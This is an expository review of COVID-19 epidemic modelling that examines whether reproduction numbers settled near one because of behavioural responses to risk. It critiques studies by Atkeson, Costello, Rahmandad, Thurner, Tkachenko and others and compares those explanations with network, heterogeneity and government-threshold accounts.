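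Which contacts people give up can matter more than how many. Ian Spicknall, Emily Pollock and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Impact of Sexual Networks in the Transmission of Monkeypox virus*, estimated that one-time partnerships made up about 3% of partnerships on a given day but accounted for about half of transmission. In their simulations, a 40% cut in one-time partnerships reduced the share of men who caught the disease by 20% to 31%. The survey suggests that many men made the kind of change that slows the disease most. But it relied on volunteers' reports of their own behaviour, and vaccination was expanding at the same time. It is therefore better evidence that there was a strong voluntary response than of how much that response changed Rt.

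### Relaxation after vaccination

If people cut contacts because infection is dangerous, they should increase them when a vaccine makes infection less dangerous. Suppose contacts are at half their normal level and half the population receives a vaccine that blocks 80% of infections. If nobody changes their behaviour, Rt falls by 40%. If contacts then rise to 83% of normal, Rt returns to its level before vaccination. Deaths would still be lower if the vaccine also made infections milder.

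Nicolò Gozzi, Paolo Bajardi and Nicola Perra simulated vaccine rollouts in six countries, including Italy, Egypt and Peru, in *The importance of non-pharmaceutical interventions during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout* (2021). They found that much of the short-term benefit of vaccination could disappear if people relaxed their precautions early. The danger is greatest when vaccination is slow, because people still waiting for a dose may relax too.

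Early survey data showed no clear sign that vaccinated people relaxed more than others. In *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?*, Liam Wright, Andrew Steptoe and colleagues (2022) followed British adults from October 2020 to March 2021 and matched people vaccinated in January or February with similar people who were still waiting. Compliance with the guidelines rose in every group.

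These results come from a period when the UK was in lockdown for much of the time and the rules still applied to vaccinated people. The first people vaccinated were mostly old, medically vulnerable or working in health and care, and many had strong reasons to remain careful. People may also relax in response to vaccination across the whole population rather than their own dose. If everyone becomes less cautious as fewer people die, comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people will not detect this change.

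## Whether reproduction numbers settle near one

If people cut their contacts when infections rise and resume them when infections fall, Rt should keep returning to one. Several research groups report that it did so almost everywhere during COVID-19. This pattern is only partly evidence about behaviour, because no epidemic can grow or shrink quickly for long, however people behave.

### The pattern in deaths and cases

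In August 2020, Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020), in *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, described four regularities in deaths across countries and US states:

1. The growth rate of daily deaths fell from a wide range of high levels to nearly zero within 20 to 30 days of a place's 25th death.
2. Growth rates then stayed around zero or below everywhere.
3. The standard deviation of growth rates between places fell very quickly in the first ten days and then stayed fairly low.
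4. In a range of epidemic models, these facts imply that Rt fell from widely differing levels and then stayed around one almost everywhere.

They argued that researchers who ignore these facts may exaggerate what government orders achieved.

The journal version of *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* (Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, 2024) uses a new statistical method and changes the second and third facts. Growth rates still fell quickly in the first 30 days, but then they "fluctuated substantially around 0%". The standard deviation between places still dropped in the first ten days but "remained high afterward", so the claim that places became alike no longer holds. The fourth fact now includes correspondingly wider swings in Rt. If growth swings between −5% and 5% a day and γ is 0.2, Rt swings between 0.75 and 1.25, and at the upper end deaths double every two weeks.

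In *Consistent pattern of epidemic slowing across many geographies*, Ben-Nun, Riley and colleagues (2022) found more uniformity in the first wave. They fitted an epidemic model with a flexible Rt to daily deaths between January and October 2020 in the 48 contiguous US states, the District of Columbia and 89 locations elsewhere. When they counted time from each place's first death, Rt started at two or more, fell roughly exponentially and then stayed around one for many days. Rt also became more similar across places, but deaths per person did not. Response functions predict this combination if some populations respond more strongly than others.

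Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) make the broadest claim, in *A missing behavioural feedback in COVID-19 models is the key to several puzzles*. They report that Rt averaged 0.97 over more than 140,000 daily estimates from all countries up to May 2022, and that the averages for 140 countries lay between 0.9 and 1.1. They find this surprising because countries differ so much in age, culture and economic activity. They argue that responses to risk make one an attractor, meaning that Rt moves back towards it after a disturbance.

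Costello, Watts and Howe (2023), in *A model of behavioural response to risk accurately predicts the statistical distribution*, propose a specific mechanism. Each person accepts a fixed daily risk of infection, X, and people who are aware of the epidemic adjust their contacts to keep their risk at that level. With K for normal contacts and p for the chance of infection per contact, an aware person's contacts are:

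K / (1 + (pK/X)·I)

This is the curve that Capasso and Serio used, with a responsiveness of pK/X. In the simulations, K is 10, p is 0.03 and X is 1 in 5,000, so aware people halve their contacts when only 0.07% of the population is infected. New infections rise, fall back and then fluctuate around a constant level until the population reaches herd immunity.

Costello and colleagues tested the model on reported cases and estimates of Rt from February 2020 to June 2022. They calculated the median Rt for each of 184 countries, and the mean of these medians was 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.01).

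### Why an average near one proves little

Average Rt was weak evidence for Manrubia and Zanette's mechanism, and it is just as weak in real data. In the SIR model, adding up the growth rate of infections, γ(Rt − 1), over T days gives the change in the logarithm of prevalence, so:

average of (Rt − 1) = ln(I_end / I_start) / (γT)

If infections rise tenfold over 300 days and γ is 0.2, the right side is 2.3 divided by 60, so Rt averages 1.04. The average is the same whether fear, lockdowns, immunity or the weather stopped infections from rising. Even a rise from one infected person in a million to one in ten over two years gives an average of only 1.08.

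The band from 0.9 to 1.1 excludes very little. The daily estimates use the method in *Tracking R of COVID-19* (Arroyo-Marioli, Bullano and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that people are infectious for seven days. Under that assumption, a country's two-year average falls outside the band only if its recorded infections rise or fall by a factor of more than 30,000 between the start and end of that period.

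The overall average of 0.97 is harder to explain than a value of exactly one, because over two years it implies that infections in a typical country fell to about a twentieth of their starting level. By the spring of 2022, most countries were recording far more cases than in the first weeks of their outbreaks, so such a fall is implausible. Long gaps in reporting probably lowered the average, because the method treats missing cases as a shrinking epidemic.

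Rt can average one even in a model without any behavioural response. In the worked epidemic, with a constant β and an R0 of 2.5, prevalence rises from one in a million to 23% and eventually falls back to one in a million. Over that period, Rt drops from 2.5 to about 0.27, but its average is exactly one.

A median is less tightly constrained, but it will be close to one for any disease that keeps returning, provided infections take about as long to rise as to fall. Seasonal influenza would probably pass this test even if nobody changed their behaviour. Costello and colleagues chose a test period that favours their prediction. For each country, they kept only the days up to the last one on which Rt rose through one, and they dropped six countries where Rt was always below one. They reason that Rt must stay below one after herd immunity. But the rule also removes the final run of values below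 one from any country where infections were falling in June 2022, which raises that country's median.

### What would be better evidence

The speed of the first fall in Rt is not, by itself, strong evidence against a constant β. In a hypothetical state of five million people, where R0 is 2.5, γ is 0.2, 0.5% of infected people die and nobody changes their behaviour, daily deaths stop growing about 23 days after the 25th death. That is within the 20 to 30 days of Atkeson and colleagues' first fact. The toll is what reveals the constant β, because by then about 9,200 people have died and 60% of the population has caught the disease.

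Real epidemics slowed after far fewer infections than herd immunity would require. In a 2020 column for VoxEU, Gans noted that Rt in the United States had fallen from about three to about one and stayed there, although recorded cases amounted to only 1.3% of the population. Even if the true number of infections was ten times higher, it was still far below the 60% threshold. The early fall in Rt at such low infection levels is good evidence that something other than ordinary herd immunity reduced transmission, but not that Rt returns to one after a disturbance.

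Whether Rt settles near one also depends on the size of its swings. Suppose that Rt alternates monthly between 0.95 and 1.05 in one country and between 0.5 and 1.5 in another. Both average one, but with γ at 0.2, a month of growth increases infections by 35% in the first country and twentyfold in the second. Only the first country's Rt could be said to have settled. The revised facts of Atkeson and colleagues suggest that many places were somewhere in between.

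The national reproduction number can also stay near one while regional numbers swing, because it is an average across time, places and social groups (Pellis et al., 2022). If Rt is 1.5 in one region and 0.6 in another with the same number of infected people, the national figure is 1.05. Ben-Nun and colleagues estimate that Rt in Texas rose to slightly above 1.5 in the early summer of 2020, while Gans says the national figure stayed around one throughout the outbreaks in Texas, Florida, Arizona and California.

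The second measurement is how fast Rt returns to one. In the earlier example with an exponential response function and no delay, any small gap between Rt and one halves about every four days. With a one-week delay, Rt overshoots and takes several weeks to settle. If Rt stays well above one for months while most people are still susceptible, the response must be weak, slow or fading.

Finally, Rt should fall after infections have been high and rise after they have been low. Jadbabaie and colleagues found this in US states, where contacts fell faster when cases were high. However, errors in the data can produce the same result. Suppose true infections are flat at 1,000 a week, and a laboratory backlog adds 200 cases to one week's count. Recorded cases then fall by 17% the next week, so a high count seems to predict a fall. Predicting case growth from earlier deaths or hospital admissions would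 reduce this problem, because their errors are mostly unrelated to errors in case counts.

### The Cauchy test

Costello and colleagues also propose a test that looks much more demanding, because it predicts a whole distribution without any free parameters. Let u be the change in daily new infections over the last L days, and v the change over the L days before that. They calculate:

D = (u + v) / (u − v)

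If u and v are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, D follows the standard Cauchy distribution. This distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, a centre of zero and a scale of one. The median of D estimates the centre, and the median of its absolute value estimates the scale.

In an earlier version, *Homeostatic behavioural response to COVID-19 infections returns R to a set-point*, Costello, Watts and Howe (2022) estimated a centre of 0.02 and a scale of 1.02 using a lag of six days. The observed distribution closely matched the predicted one, with a correlation of 0.9997 between their cumulative probabilities. They took this as support for a response that returns infections to a preferred level.

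The problem is the assumption that u and v are independent. If infections were unusually high L days ago, they had probably risen to that point, so v is probably positive. If people respond by pushing infections back to their usual level, u is negative. A return to a fixed level therefore makes a fall more likely after a rise, which contradicts independence.

The absolute value of D is greater than one exactly when u and v have the same sign, so a scale of one means that a rise in infections is followed by another rise about as often as by a fall. A random walk behaves the same way, because each step is independent of the last and nothing pulls it back.

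If daily counts are independent noise around a fixed level, each with variance s², the numerator of D is the difference between two counts and has variance 2s². The denominator is today's count plus the earliest count minus twice the middle one, so its variance is s² + s² + 4s² = 6s². The scale is therefore √(2/6), or 0.58. More generally, if a share r of any gap from the usual level remains after L days, the scale is √((1 + r)/(3 − r)).

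| Pattern of new infections | Scale | Changes followed by another in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise around a fixed level | 0.58 | 33% |
| Half of any gap remains after L days | 0.77 | 42% |
| 90% of any gap remains after L days | 0.95 | 48% |
| Random walk with no drift | 1.00 | 50% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2022 data | 1.02 | 51% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2023 data | 1.08 | 52% |

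The values in the last column are calculated assuming that D follows a Cauchy distribution. The random walk's scale lies between the observed scale and the scales of all the patterns that return to a fixed level, so the fit does not show a return to a fixed level.

The prediction also failed its first test in the 2023 version. The scale averaged 1.08 across 184 countries and lags of 7 to 30 days, with a confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.10, which excludes one. Costello and colleagues suggested that the test period included the start of a new wave in some countries. They dropped countries with ten or fewer days of data after the end of the test period and got 1.04, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.08. They call this a post-hoc test in the article, but in the abstract they give only the second interval and say that all the estimates agreed with the predictions.

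None of this refutes the behavioural explanation. A delayed response produces waves, and within a wave one rise usually follows another, which raises the scale. Random errors in daily counts lower it, so different mixtures of waves and errors could give a scale of one, with or without a behavioural response. The Cauchy shape is not distinctive either, because a perfectly regular wave that repeats every 28 days produces a standard Cauchy distribution when the lag is seven days.

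Costello and colleagues' last prediction is that high infection counts follow a power law with an exponent of two, and they estimated an exponent of 2.06 (1.97 to 2.15). Their derivation assumes that high infections decline exponentially, so the time spent near any level is inversely proportional to that level. But exponential growth and decline occur in almost every epidemic model, including those with a constant transmission rate β. The derivation's rate of decline is 1 in 5,000 per day, at which infections would take more than nine years to halve. Actual waves of COVID-19 fell within weeks, so this mechanism can't be the source of the pattern.

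### Smoothing, testing and imported cases

The method used to estimate Rt can make it look steadier than it was. Arroyo-Marioli and colleagues calculate infections from reported cases, then estimate their growth rate with a Kalman smoother, a statistical method that separates a slowly changing signal from noise. The smoother treats Rt as a random walk and estimates its value on each date using data from the whole period, including later dates. This smoothing leaves the average almost unchanged but flattens sharp peaks and troughs.

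*A farewell to R* describes a simpler estimator that divides the cases in a recent window, such as the last seven days, by those in an equally long window a few days earlier. If each transmission takes four days and Rt jumps from 1 to 1.5 for three days, the seven-day estimate never rises above about 1.2. Ben-Nun and colleagues' method also misses short swings, because it allows Rt at most five levels, takes about a week to move between them, and reports the average of the last two weeks.

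Assuming too short an infectious period makes countries' reproduction numbers look more alike, as does assuming too short a generation interval. A reproduction number estimated at 1.5 with a seven-day infectious period would be 1.36 with five days and 1.57 with eight.

Individual estimates of Rt are often imprecise. Arroyo-Marioli and colleagues put Rt in the United States at 0.92 in early May 2020, but the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 1.66, which is compatible with both rapid decline and rapid growth.

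Undercounting does not bias estimates of Rt if testing detects a constant share of infections, because the growth rate of cases is then unaffected. But if that share doubles over two weeks while true infections are flat, recorded cases grow by 5% a day and the estimate is 1.35. The detected share probably rose in a similar way in the United States, where the number of daily tests increased 45-fold between 8 and 25 March 2020. Arroyo-Marioli and colleagues warn that their early American estimates are likely to be too high for this reason. The estimate is too low if infections keep growing after laboratories reach capacity, because recorded cases then level off and Rt appears to have settled near one.

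To look for an effect of testing, Costello and colleagues compared countries where Rt rose with the number of tests and countries where it fell. The median Rt was about the same in both groups. But a median near one is likely in any country with repeated waves, so this comparison couldn't have detected a distortion in the size or timing of swings in Rt.

Parag (2021), in *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence*, warns that several standard methods become unstable when there are very few cases. Imported cases can also bias estimates towards one. Suppose ten travellers a day test positive in quarantine and infect nobody. Recorded cases are flat, so an estimator that doesn't separate imported from local cases gives an Rt of one, although the true figure is zero. Arroyo-Marioli and colleagues suggest that imported cases may explain why their estimate for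 China drifted up towards one in late March and April 2020.

### Countries that eliminated the virus

Imported cases matter most where local transmission has stopped. Golding, Price and colleagues report in *A modelling approach to estimate the transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2* that Taiwan, Thailand, New Zealand and Australia all had long periods of elimination in 2020 and early 2021. Rt has no meaning where no one is infected, so these countries had not settled at one, even if a database lists their Rt as one.

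Costello and colleagues compare their simulations with estimated Rt in New Zealand, China, Ireland and Iceland. In all four countries, estimated Rt fell steeply to about 0.5, rebounded and then varied around one. Its correlation with simulated Rt over roughly the first 150 days was between 0.81 and 0.96. A delayed response would produce this steep fall and rebound. But any two series that start high and drop quickly will correlate well, and New Zealand's later values come partly from months with almost no local infections.

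Golding and colleagues avoid the problem in Australia by estimating what they call transmission potential, the average number of people one case would infect if the virus were present. They infer it from surveys of contacts and physical distancing, mobile phone data, and the time health services take to detect cases. They estimate that local Rt fell below one in New South Wales and Victoria by 22 March 2020, about a week before stay-at-home restrictions began, although governments had started introducing other distancing rules on 16 March.

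Local cases in Australia had almost disappeared by early April. People gradually went back to seeing each other and became less careful about keeping their distance, and governments eased restrictions from May. By early June, transmission potential was above one in most states, although many of them had no local cases. People became less cautious when the danger was low, as behavioural models predict, but infections did not climb back to a steady level because quarantine kept most infected travellers away from everyone else. When the virus did get through, New South Wales contained a series of outbreaks, the largest with hundreds of cases, while Victoria had widespread transmission from June to October.

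### Uneven first waves and larger later ones

Outside these countries, Rt often passed through one without staying there. Rahmandad and colleagues count between three and seven peaks per country by 2022. Rt crosses one at every peak and trough, so in a country with repeated waves it can average one while rarely being close to it.

Ben-Nun and colleagues sort first waves into four shapes: a single spring peak (New York), a single summer peak (Florida), peaks in both seasons (Georgia), and a long, broad shoulder (California). Brazil and Mexico had wide peaks lasting more than three months, which look most like a quasi-equilibrium. In Pennsylvania, Rt fell from about 3 to just below one in May, stayed there until July, and then rose to about 1.27. At that level, with γ = 0.2, infections double in about two weeks.

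In an earlier version of their article, Ben-Nun and colleagues report that Rt then rose in the last three or four months of 2020 in nearly all the northern locations and in many southern ones, including South Africa. They attribute the rise to climate and to the new Alpha and Beta variants. Delta and Omicron followed, and these later waves caused more cases, hospital admissions and deaths than the first, despite vaccination.

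New variants are a problem for Manrubia and Zanette's model, which has a single, unchanging virus. In the model, successive waves get smaller and bring Rt closer to one. Costello and colleagues include variants in some of their simulations, and the median Rt is still almost exactly one, despite large swings when each variant arrives.

A variant can cause a very large wave even if people respond reliably. Suppose Rt is one when a variant 50% more transmissible takes over. Rt rises to 1.5, and people have to cut their contacts by a third to bring it back to one. If they take a month to do so, infections multiply about twentyfold in the meantime when γ is 0.2. Infections then have to fall by the same factor to return to their old level, so Rt averages one over the whole wave.

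## Competing explanations for reproduction numbers near one

Infections sometimes stay roughly level for weeks or months while most people are still susceptible. In the SIR model this requires the transmission rate to equal the recovery rate divided by the susceptible share, and nothing in the model makes that likely. In the behavioural explanation, people cut their contacts until infections stop growing. Other explanations rely on contact networks, differences in how sociable people are, or slow spread between neighbourhoods, and do not require anyone to react to danger. In another, the reaction comes from governments, which act only when hospitals are nearly full.

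### How much the behavioural model leaves unexplained

Atkeson and colleagues tested the behavioural account on deaths in 69 countries and 34 US states, from each place's 25th death to 12 November 2020. They add one term to the exponential response to daily deaths:

β = β0·exp(−a·d + ψ)

The new term ψ, the wedge, covers everything that shifts transmission at a given level of deaths, such as masks or the weather, as well as any mistake in the model. When ψ is zero, transmission is exactly what the level of deaths implies, and when ψ is 1, it is 2.7 times as high.

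They calculate the wedge for each place in three steps:

1. They smooth the daily deaths and work out β on each day. The growth of deaths gives Rt, total deaths give the susceptible share S (assuming that 0.5% of infected people die), and β is γRt/S.
2. They estimate β0 and the responsiveness a from the first phase of the epidemic only.
3. They hold those two numbers fixed and solve for the wedge, ψ = ln(β/β0) + a·d.

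Without wedges, the model reproduces the rapid fall in the growth of deaths during the first phase. However, that phase ends when the same number of daily deaths first occurs with two different transmission rates, usually soon after deaths start to fall. Until then, deaths mostly rise while transmission falls, so a curve with two free parameters will fit well whatever caused transmission to fall.

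After the first phase, the link between deaths and transmission disappears in most places. This produces large wedges even when Rt is steady. Suppose that R0 is 2.5, nearly everyone is susceptible, and every 5 daily deaths per million should halve transmission. In summer, deaths are flat at 0.2 per million a day, so Rt is one and transmission must be 40% of normal. So few deaths should have left it at 97%. In winter, deaths are flat at 12 per million a day. Transmission is again 40% of normal, but it should have fallen to 19%. The wedge is −0.9 in summer and 0.7 in winter, a fivefold change in transmission at a given level of deaths.

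Atkeson and colleagues find a change of this size in Italy. If the wedge had stayed at its value on a given day forever, the model would have predicted that between 3% and 80% of Italians would eventually catch the disease, depending on the day. In Arizona the wedge moved the other way, raising transmission at a given level of deaths. The implied R0 rose from about 1.7 at the start to above 8 by day 105.

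Large changes in the wedge can produce only small movements in Rt because people change their behavior to offset them. In one simulation, Atkeson and colleagues let the wedge halve transmission over six months and restore it over the next six. Deaths come in waves, but after the first wave Rt stays in a narrow band around one. A seasonal virus could therefore produce repeated waves in a population whose response to deaths never changes.

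Some of the wedge may also come from timing. The model assumes people react to today's deaths. In the earlier simulation, where they react to deaths from a week before, an analyst using this formula would find transmission at 2.2 times the expected level on day 7 and about a third of it on day 21, although everyone follows the same rule throughout. Such delays create wedges that last for weeks, so they can't explain Italy's quiet summer, which lasted for months.

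Atkeson and colleagues also recalculate the wedges with pandemic fatigue, which they represent by dividing the responsiveness by five after the first phase. The wedges then differ much less between places, but their median falls to about −0.5. If people had become so much less responsive, deaths should have risen further than they did, so something else must have cut transmission by about 40%. With an R0 of 2.5, that cut would lower the long-run share infected from 60% to 34%.

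The smaller differences are weak evidence for fatigue, because they would also appear if people did not respond to deaths at all. The wedge would then measure only how far transmission had fallen, which varied much less between places than deaths did. Fatigue can also explain Rt staying near one while infections rise a great deal only if people tire at just the rate that cancels their growing fear.

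### Governments that act when hospitals fill up

A government may let infections grow until hospitals are close to being overwhelmed, then close businesses and ban gatherings all at once. Transmission then falls in a step rather than smoothly. Suppose that Rt is 1.5 when a country is open and 0.8 in lockdown. With γ at 0.2, infections grow by 10% a day when the country is open and shrink by 4% a day in lockdown, so two and a half days of lockdown offset each open day. Rt then averages one.

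*Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (Bisin and Moro, 2021) simulates lockdowns that start and end at infection thresholds, in a population that also reduces its contacts voluntarily. Its subtitle refers to the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. People who know that a lockdown will start at a certain level of infections may be more or less careful below that level than they were before the rule existed.

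Full hospitals can't explain why infections levelled off in places where infections were rare. Some of the countries that Rahmandad and Lim studied had an estimated steady level of about 0.03 deaths per million a day, or two a week in a country of 10 million people. A hospital-capacity threshold could still explain the turning points of severe waves, but movement fell before most governments issued orders, which suggests that people did not always wait for orders.

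### The thermostat dispute

On the online forum LessWrong, some writers compared public behaviour to a thermostat that keeps cases at a steady level. *There Is No Control System For COVID*, a post there, rejects this explanation. People in Florida spent about 20% more time away from home than people in California, and by 1 November 2020 about 20% of Floridians had caught the virus, compared with 12% of Californians. But in the post's simulation, cutting Florida's transmission by 20% leaves only 0.75% of people infected, and a 3% cut is enough to match California.

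The simulation is so sensitive because small differences in Rt compound. With γ at 0.2, lowering Rt by 0.03 for 100 days reduces daily infections by about 45%. If behaviour worked like a thermostat, that would solve the puzzle, since people in Florida would respond to the extra infections by becoming more careful. According to the post, however, such feedback works well only when small changes in behaviour have small effects, people can adjust precisely, and they see the results at once, and none of this was true of COVID-19. Data on close contacts and time away from home also show no swings of the necessary size.

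The objection about precision is weaker than it looks because people respond to the level of deaths, not to a target for Rt. In the earlier example, deaths hold steady at 6.6 per million a day. If carelessness makes transmission 10% higher at every level of deaths, deaths rise only to 7.3 per million a day, because that level frightens people enough to stop the growth. The simulation in the post is sensitive to changes in transmission because it doesn't let people respond to the resulting deaths.

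Delayed responses are a problem for explaining a steady Rt, but not for explaining repeated waves. A reader who had worked on control systems in physics and engineering replied to the post that people and governors were reacting to the current threat with a lag of about two weeks, and that such systems are prone to oscillation, "just as we have seen". The reader recommended also reacting to how fast infections are changing and how many have accumulated. Jadbabaie and colleagues' rule for US states includes a response to how fast infections are changing. They also looked for a response to accumulated infections but didn't find one.

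The lack of swings in mobility is harder to dismiss, though if transmission depends on the square of activity, a change in activity of about 12% in either direction is enough to move Rt by a quarter. Masks or moving a dinner outdoors could account for some of the change in Rt without appearing in phone data, but steady mobility is still evidence against large changes in contact.

The post's own explanation is that only some people are vulnerable at any time, and that this group changes. In its example, each infected person exposes ten others, but only one in five can catch the virus, so R0 is 2. The first wave stops when half of the vulnerable people, or 10% of the population, have been infected. Each week some people stop being vulnerable and the same number of others, most of whom have no immunity, become vulnerable. Infections therefore rise again, in smaller waves that settle towards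 a constant level. With this model, Florida's transmission is about 20% higher than California's from the summer onwards, in line with the difference in time away from home.

Nobody in the discussion found a convincing reason why biological vulnerability would change over time. One reader suggested vitamin D, but blood levels are fairly stable over several years. The model also has trouble explaining outbreaks in prisons and meat plants, where most people caught the virus within a short time. To match California's winter wave, the post has to raise the vulnerable share from 20% to 33%, and it doesn't explain the increase.

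### Contact networks and linear growth

Thurner, Klimek and Hanel (2020), in *A network-based explanation of why most COVID-19 infection curves are linear*, observe that cumulative cases in many countries rose in a straight line for weeks, so daily cases were constant and Rt was about one. They call this almost impossible in an ordinary epidemic model without fine-tuning.

In their model, people pass the disease only to those they are linked to. Most links join people in small overlapping groups, such as families, and some reach distant people, such as colleagues. An infected person in a close group soon runs out of new people to infect, because their contacts are also each other's contacts. In a network of 1,000 people with an average of eight contacts each, the epidemic follows the usual S-shaped curve and infects 98% of the population. With three contacts each, cumulative cases rise almost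 in a straight line and stop at about 17% of the population, whereas the SIR model predicts about 77%.

They estimate a critical number of contacts that separates the two patterns:

critical number ≈ 1 + 2/[r·D·(1 + ε)]

Here r is the daily chance of infecting a contact, D is the number of days a person is infectious, and ε is the share of links that reach distant people. For COVID-19 they use D = 14, r = 1.5% and ε = 30%. The formula gives about 8.3, and their simulations give 7.2. They assume that people normally have about five contacts, so they expect linear growth.

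Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi (2021), in *Infection curves on small-world networks*, repeated the simulations and found an error in this reasoning. Thurner and colleagues took low variation in daily cases as a sign of linear growth, but daily cases also vary little when an epidemic is dying out and there are hardly any. Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi found that R0 is below one when contacts are below the critical number, and that long periods of linear growth are possible only when contacts are very close to that number.

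In their *Reply to Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi* (2021), Thurner and colleagues say they always meant their claim to apply only to reproduction numbers close to one. But their original article describes a number of contacts "below which linear infection curves must occur". If linear curves require Rt to be near one already, the network doesn't explain why Rt was near one in so many countries.

The infection risk per contact for COVID-19 is also evidence against the explanation. Thurner and colleagues use five contacts to represent normal life. Each contact has a 19% chance of catching the disease over the whole infectious period, so a person with five contacts infects at most 0.95 others on average. An epidemic that starts from thousands of cases would then shrink slowly, which can look like a straight line for a month, but it could never have grown by 30% a day. Thurner and colleagues start their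 simulation of the United States on 7 April 2020, after the fast growth.

Networks may still affect transmission after people have cut their contacts. *Inferring the effect of interventions on COVID-19 transmission networks*, a study of Germany in 2020, argues that strict contact rules concentrate people's contacts in a single household or work team, where almost everyone meets everyone else. If so, the network is partly a result of policy and caution, and its clustering reduces transmission more than one would expect from the number of contacts alone.

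### Uneven and changing social activity

People who meet many others tend to catch a disease early and pass it on to many. Once they are immune, the remaining susceptible people spread it less, so Rt falls faster than the susceptible share does. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, write this as:

Rt = R0·S^λ

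They call λ the immunity factor. It is 1 if everyone is alike, which gives the standard SIR model. The herd immunity threshold is 1 − R0^(−1/λ). With an R0 of 2.5, the threshold is 60% if λ is 1, 37% if λ is 2 and 20% if λ is 4. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, get a threshold of about 40% from fixed differences in age and activity.

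Fixed differences between people can't explain large second waves, because a population that has passed its herd immunity threshold should stay protected. The LessWrong post makes this objection, pointing out that the winter waves in Florida and Texas were much worse than the summer ones. Tkachenko and colleagues answer it by distinguishing lasting differences from temporary ones. Someone who goes to many parties in March may stay at home in September, while a neighbour does the reverse. The first wave infects those who are active at the time and stops early. As other people become active, the protection fades.

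They estimate an immunity factor of about 4 to 5 for the first wave and about 2 for the long term. The first estimate comes mainly from New York City and Chicago, where Rt kept falling as more people were infected. The New York City data give 4.5, or about 4.1 after correcting for mobility. They also find that US states with more infections had larger falls in Rt by 17 May 2020.

Greater caution in response to deaths would produce the same pattern, since states with more infections also had more deaths. The city estimates come from weeks when stay-at-home orders were in force, and correcting for mobility can't remove the effect of masks or of keeping further apart. The immunity factor of 4 to 5 therefore probably reflects some caution as well as immunity.

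Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic social behavior coupled to COVID-19 dynamics*, turn the idea into a model of waves and plateaus in which nobody reacts to the epidemic. Each person's activity varies at random and drifts back to their own average over about 30 days. A quantity h measures how far infection has removed the people who are currently most active, and it lowers the reproduction number to:

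Rt = R·S^λ/(1 + h)²

Here R is what the reproduction number would be under current restrictions and weather if nobody were immune. New infections raise h, and it fades as people's activity changes. Setting Rt to one and h to a constant, while nearly everyone is susceptible, gives the level at which infections first settle:

new infections per day = (k/τ)·(√R − 1)

The number k describes how evenly activity is spread at any moment, and τ is 30 days. With the paper's k of 0.4 and a fatality rate of 0.5%, an R of 2.5 gives a plateau of 39 deaths per million a day, an R of 1.2 gives about 6, and an R of 1.01 gives 0.3. For deaths to settle at 0.03 per million a day, R must be within about 0.1% of one. The model therefore explains plateaus well when many people are being infected, but when few are, it needs nearly as much fine-tuning as the SIR model.

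### Spread from neighbour to neighbour

Epidemics also slow down because people mostly meet those who live nearby. Bisin and Moro (2021), in *Learning Epidemiology by Doing*, simulate a city of 26,600 people who each move a short distance every day and can infect only those close to them. The epidemic starts with 30 infected people in one part of the city. Infected people near the original outbreak are soon surrounded by others who have already recovered, so many of their contacts cause no new infections, although most of the city is still susceptible. Bisin and Moro call this local herd immunity.

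Local spread can bring Rt towards one even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose that infection spreads outwards in a circle whose edge advances at a constant speed. New infections occur at the edge, so their daily number grows in proportion to time. After 50 days it is growing by 2% a day, which implies an Rt of 1.1 if the recovery rate γ is 0.2 per day. Long journeys weaken the effect, because each infected traveller can start a new circle.

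The SIR model predicts the same epidemic wherever the first cases are, and whether people have many safe contacts or a few risky ones, as long as β is the same. Bisin and Moro show that both matter when people meet mainly their neighbours. The effect of caution also depends on geography, so two cities with equally responsive residents can have different epidemics. In Bisin and Moro's artificial data, comparing places before and after a lockdown fails to recover the policy's average effect if places with different geography adopt it at different times.

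### Observations that separate the accounts

The explanations differ most in what they imply for average contacts and in whether they allow infections to level off when very few people have been infected.

| Account | Average contacts as infections rise | Can infections level off when 1% have been infected? | Cause of later waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People respond to risk | Fall | Yes | Delay, fading caution, seasons or new variants |
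| Governments respond to full hospitals | Fall suddenly near capacity | Yes, if the infections come quickly enough to fill hospitals | Reopening |
| Fixed differences in activity | Stay the same | No | None until immunity fades |
| Changing activity | Stay the same | Only if R is already close to one | Other people become active |
| Clustered or local spread | Stay the same | Only if infections are tightly concentrated | Infection reaches new groups or places |

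Evidence from the first months of 2020 supports the top two rows, because contacts fell sharply and infections peaked far below herd immunity. In Austria, only about 0.3% of people in a random survey around the first peak tested positive. The immunity factor would have to be about 90 to bring Rt from 2.5 to one when 1% of people are immune, but the highest estimates are about 5. Local immunity could bring Rt to one only if infections were concentrated in a small part of the country. According to the LessWrong post, however, nobody had found groups in which 80% or 90% had been infected.

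The evidence on the steep falls that followed first waves is more mixed. Atkeson and colleagues need large negative wedges for Italy, New York and Japan. Tkachenko and colleagues estimate that about 24% of people in Lombardy and 30% in New York City had been infected by June 2020. With an immunity factor of 4, that would cut Rt to roughly a third of R0 in Lombardy and a quarter in New York City, so uneven activity could account for much of the wedge there. It can't do so in Japan, where deaths imply that only about 0.3% of people had been infected by November, which would lower Rt by about 1% with the same immunity factor.

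The evidence against a purely behavioural account is stronger for the later part of the pandemic. In Austria, Thurner and colleagues compared Rt with changes in mobility measured by mobile phones, and concluded that mobility affected Rt too weakly to explain why Rt fluctuated around one. Tkachenko and colleagues found that visits to shops and places of recreation in all four regions of the United States changed only slowly between mid-July 2020 and mid-February 2021, a period in which the winter wave peaked and fell. This suggests that immunity among the most active people helped to end the wave, although people may also have responded in other ways, such as by meeting fewer friends at home or wearing better masks.

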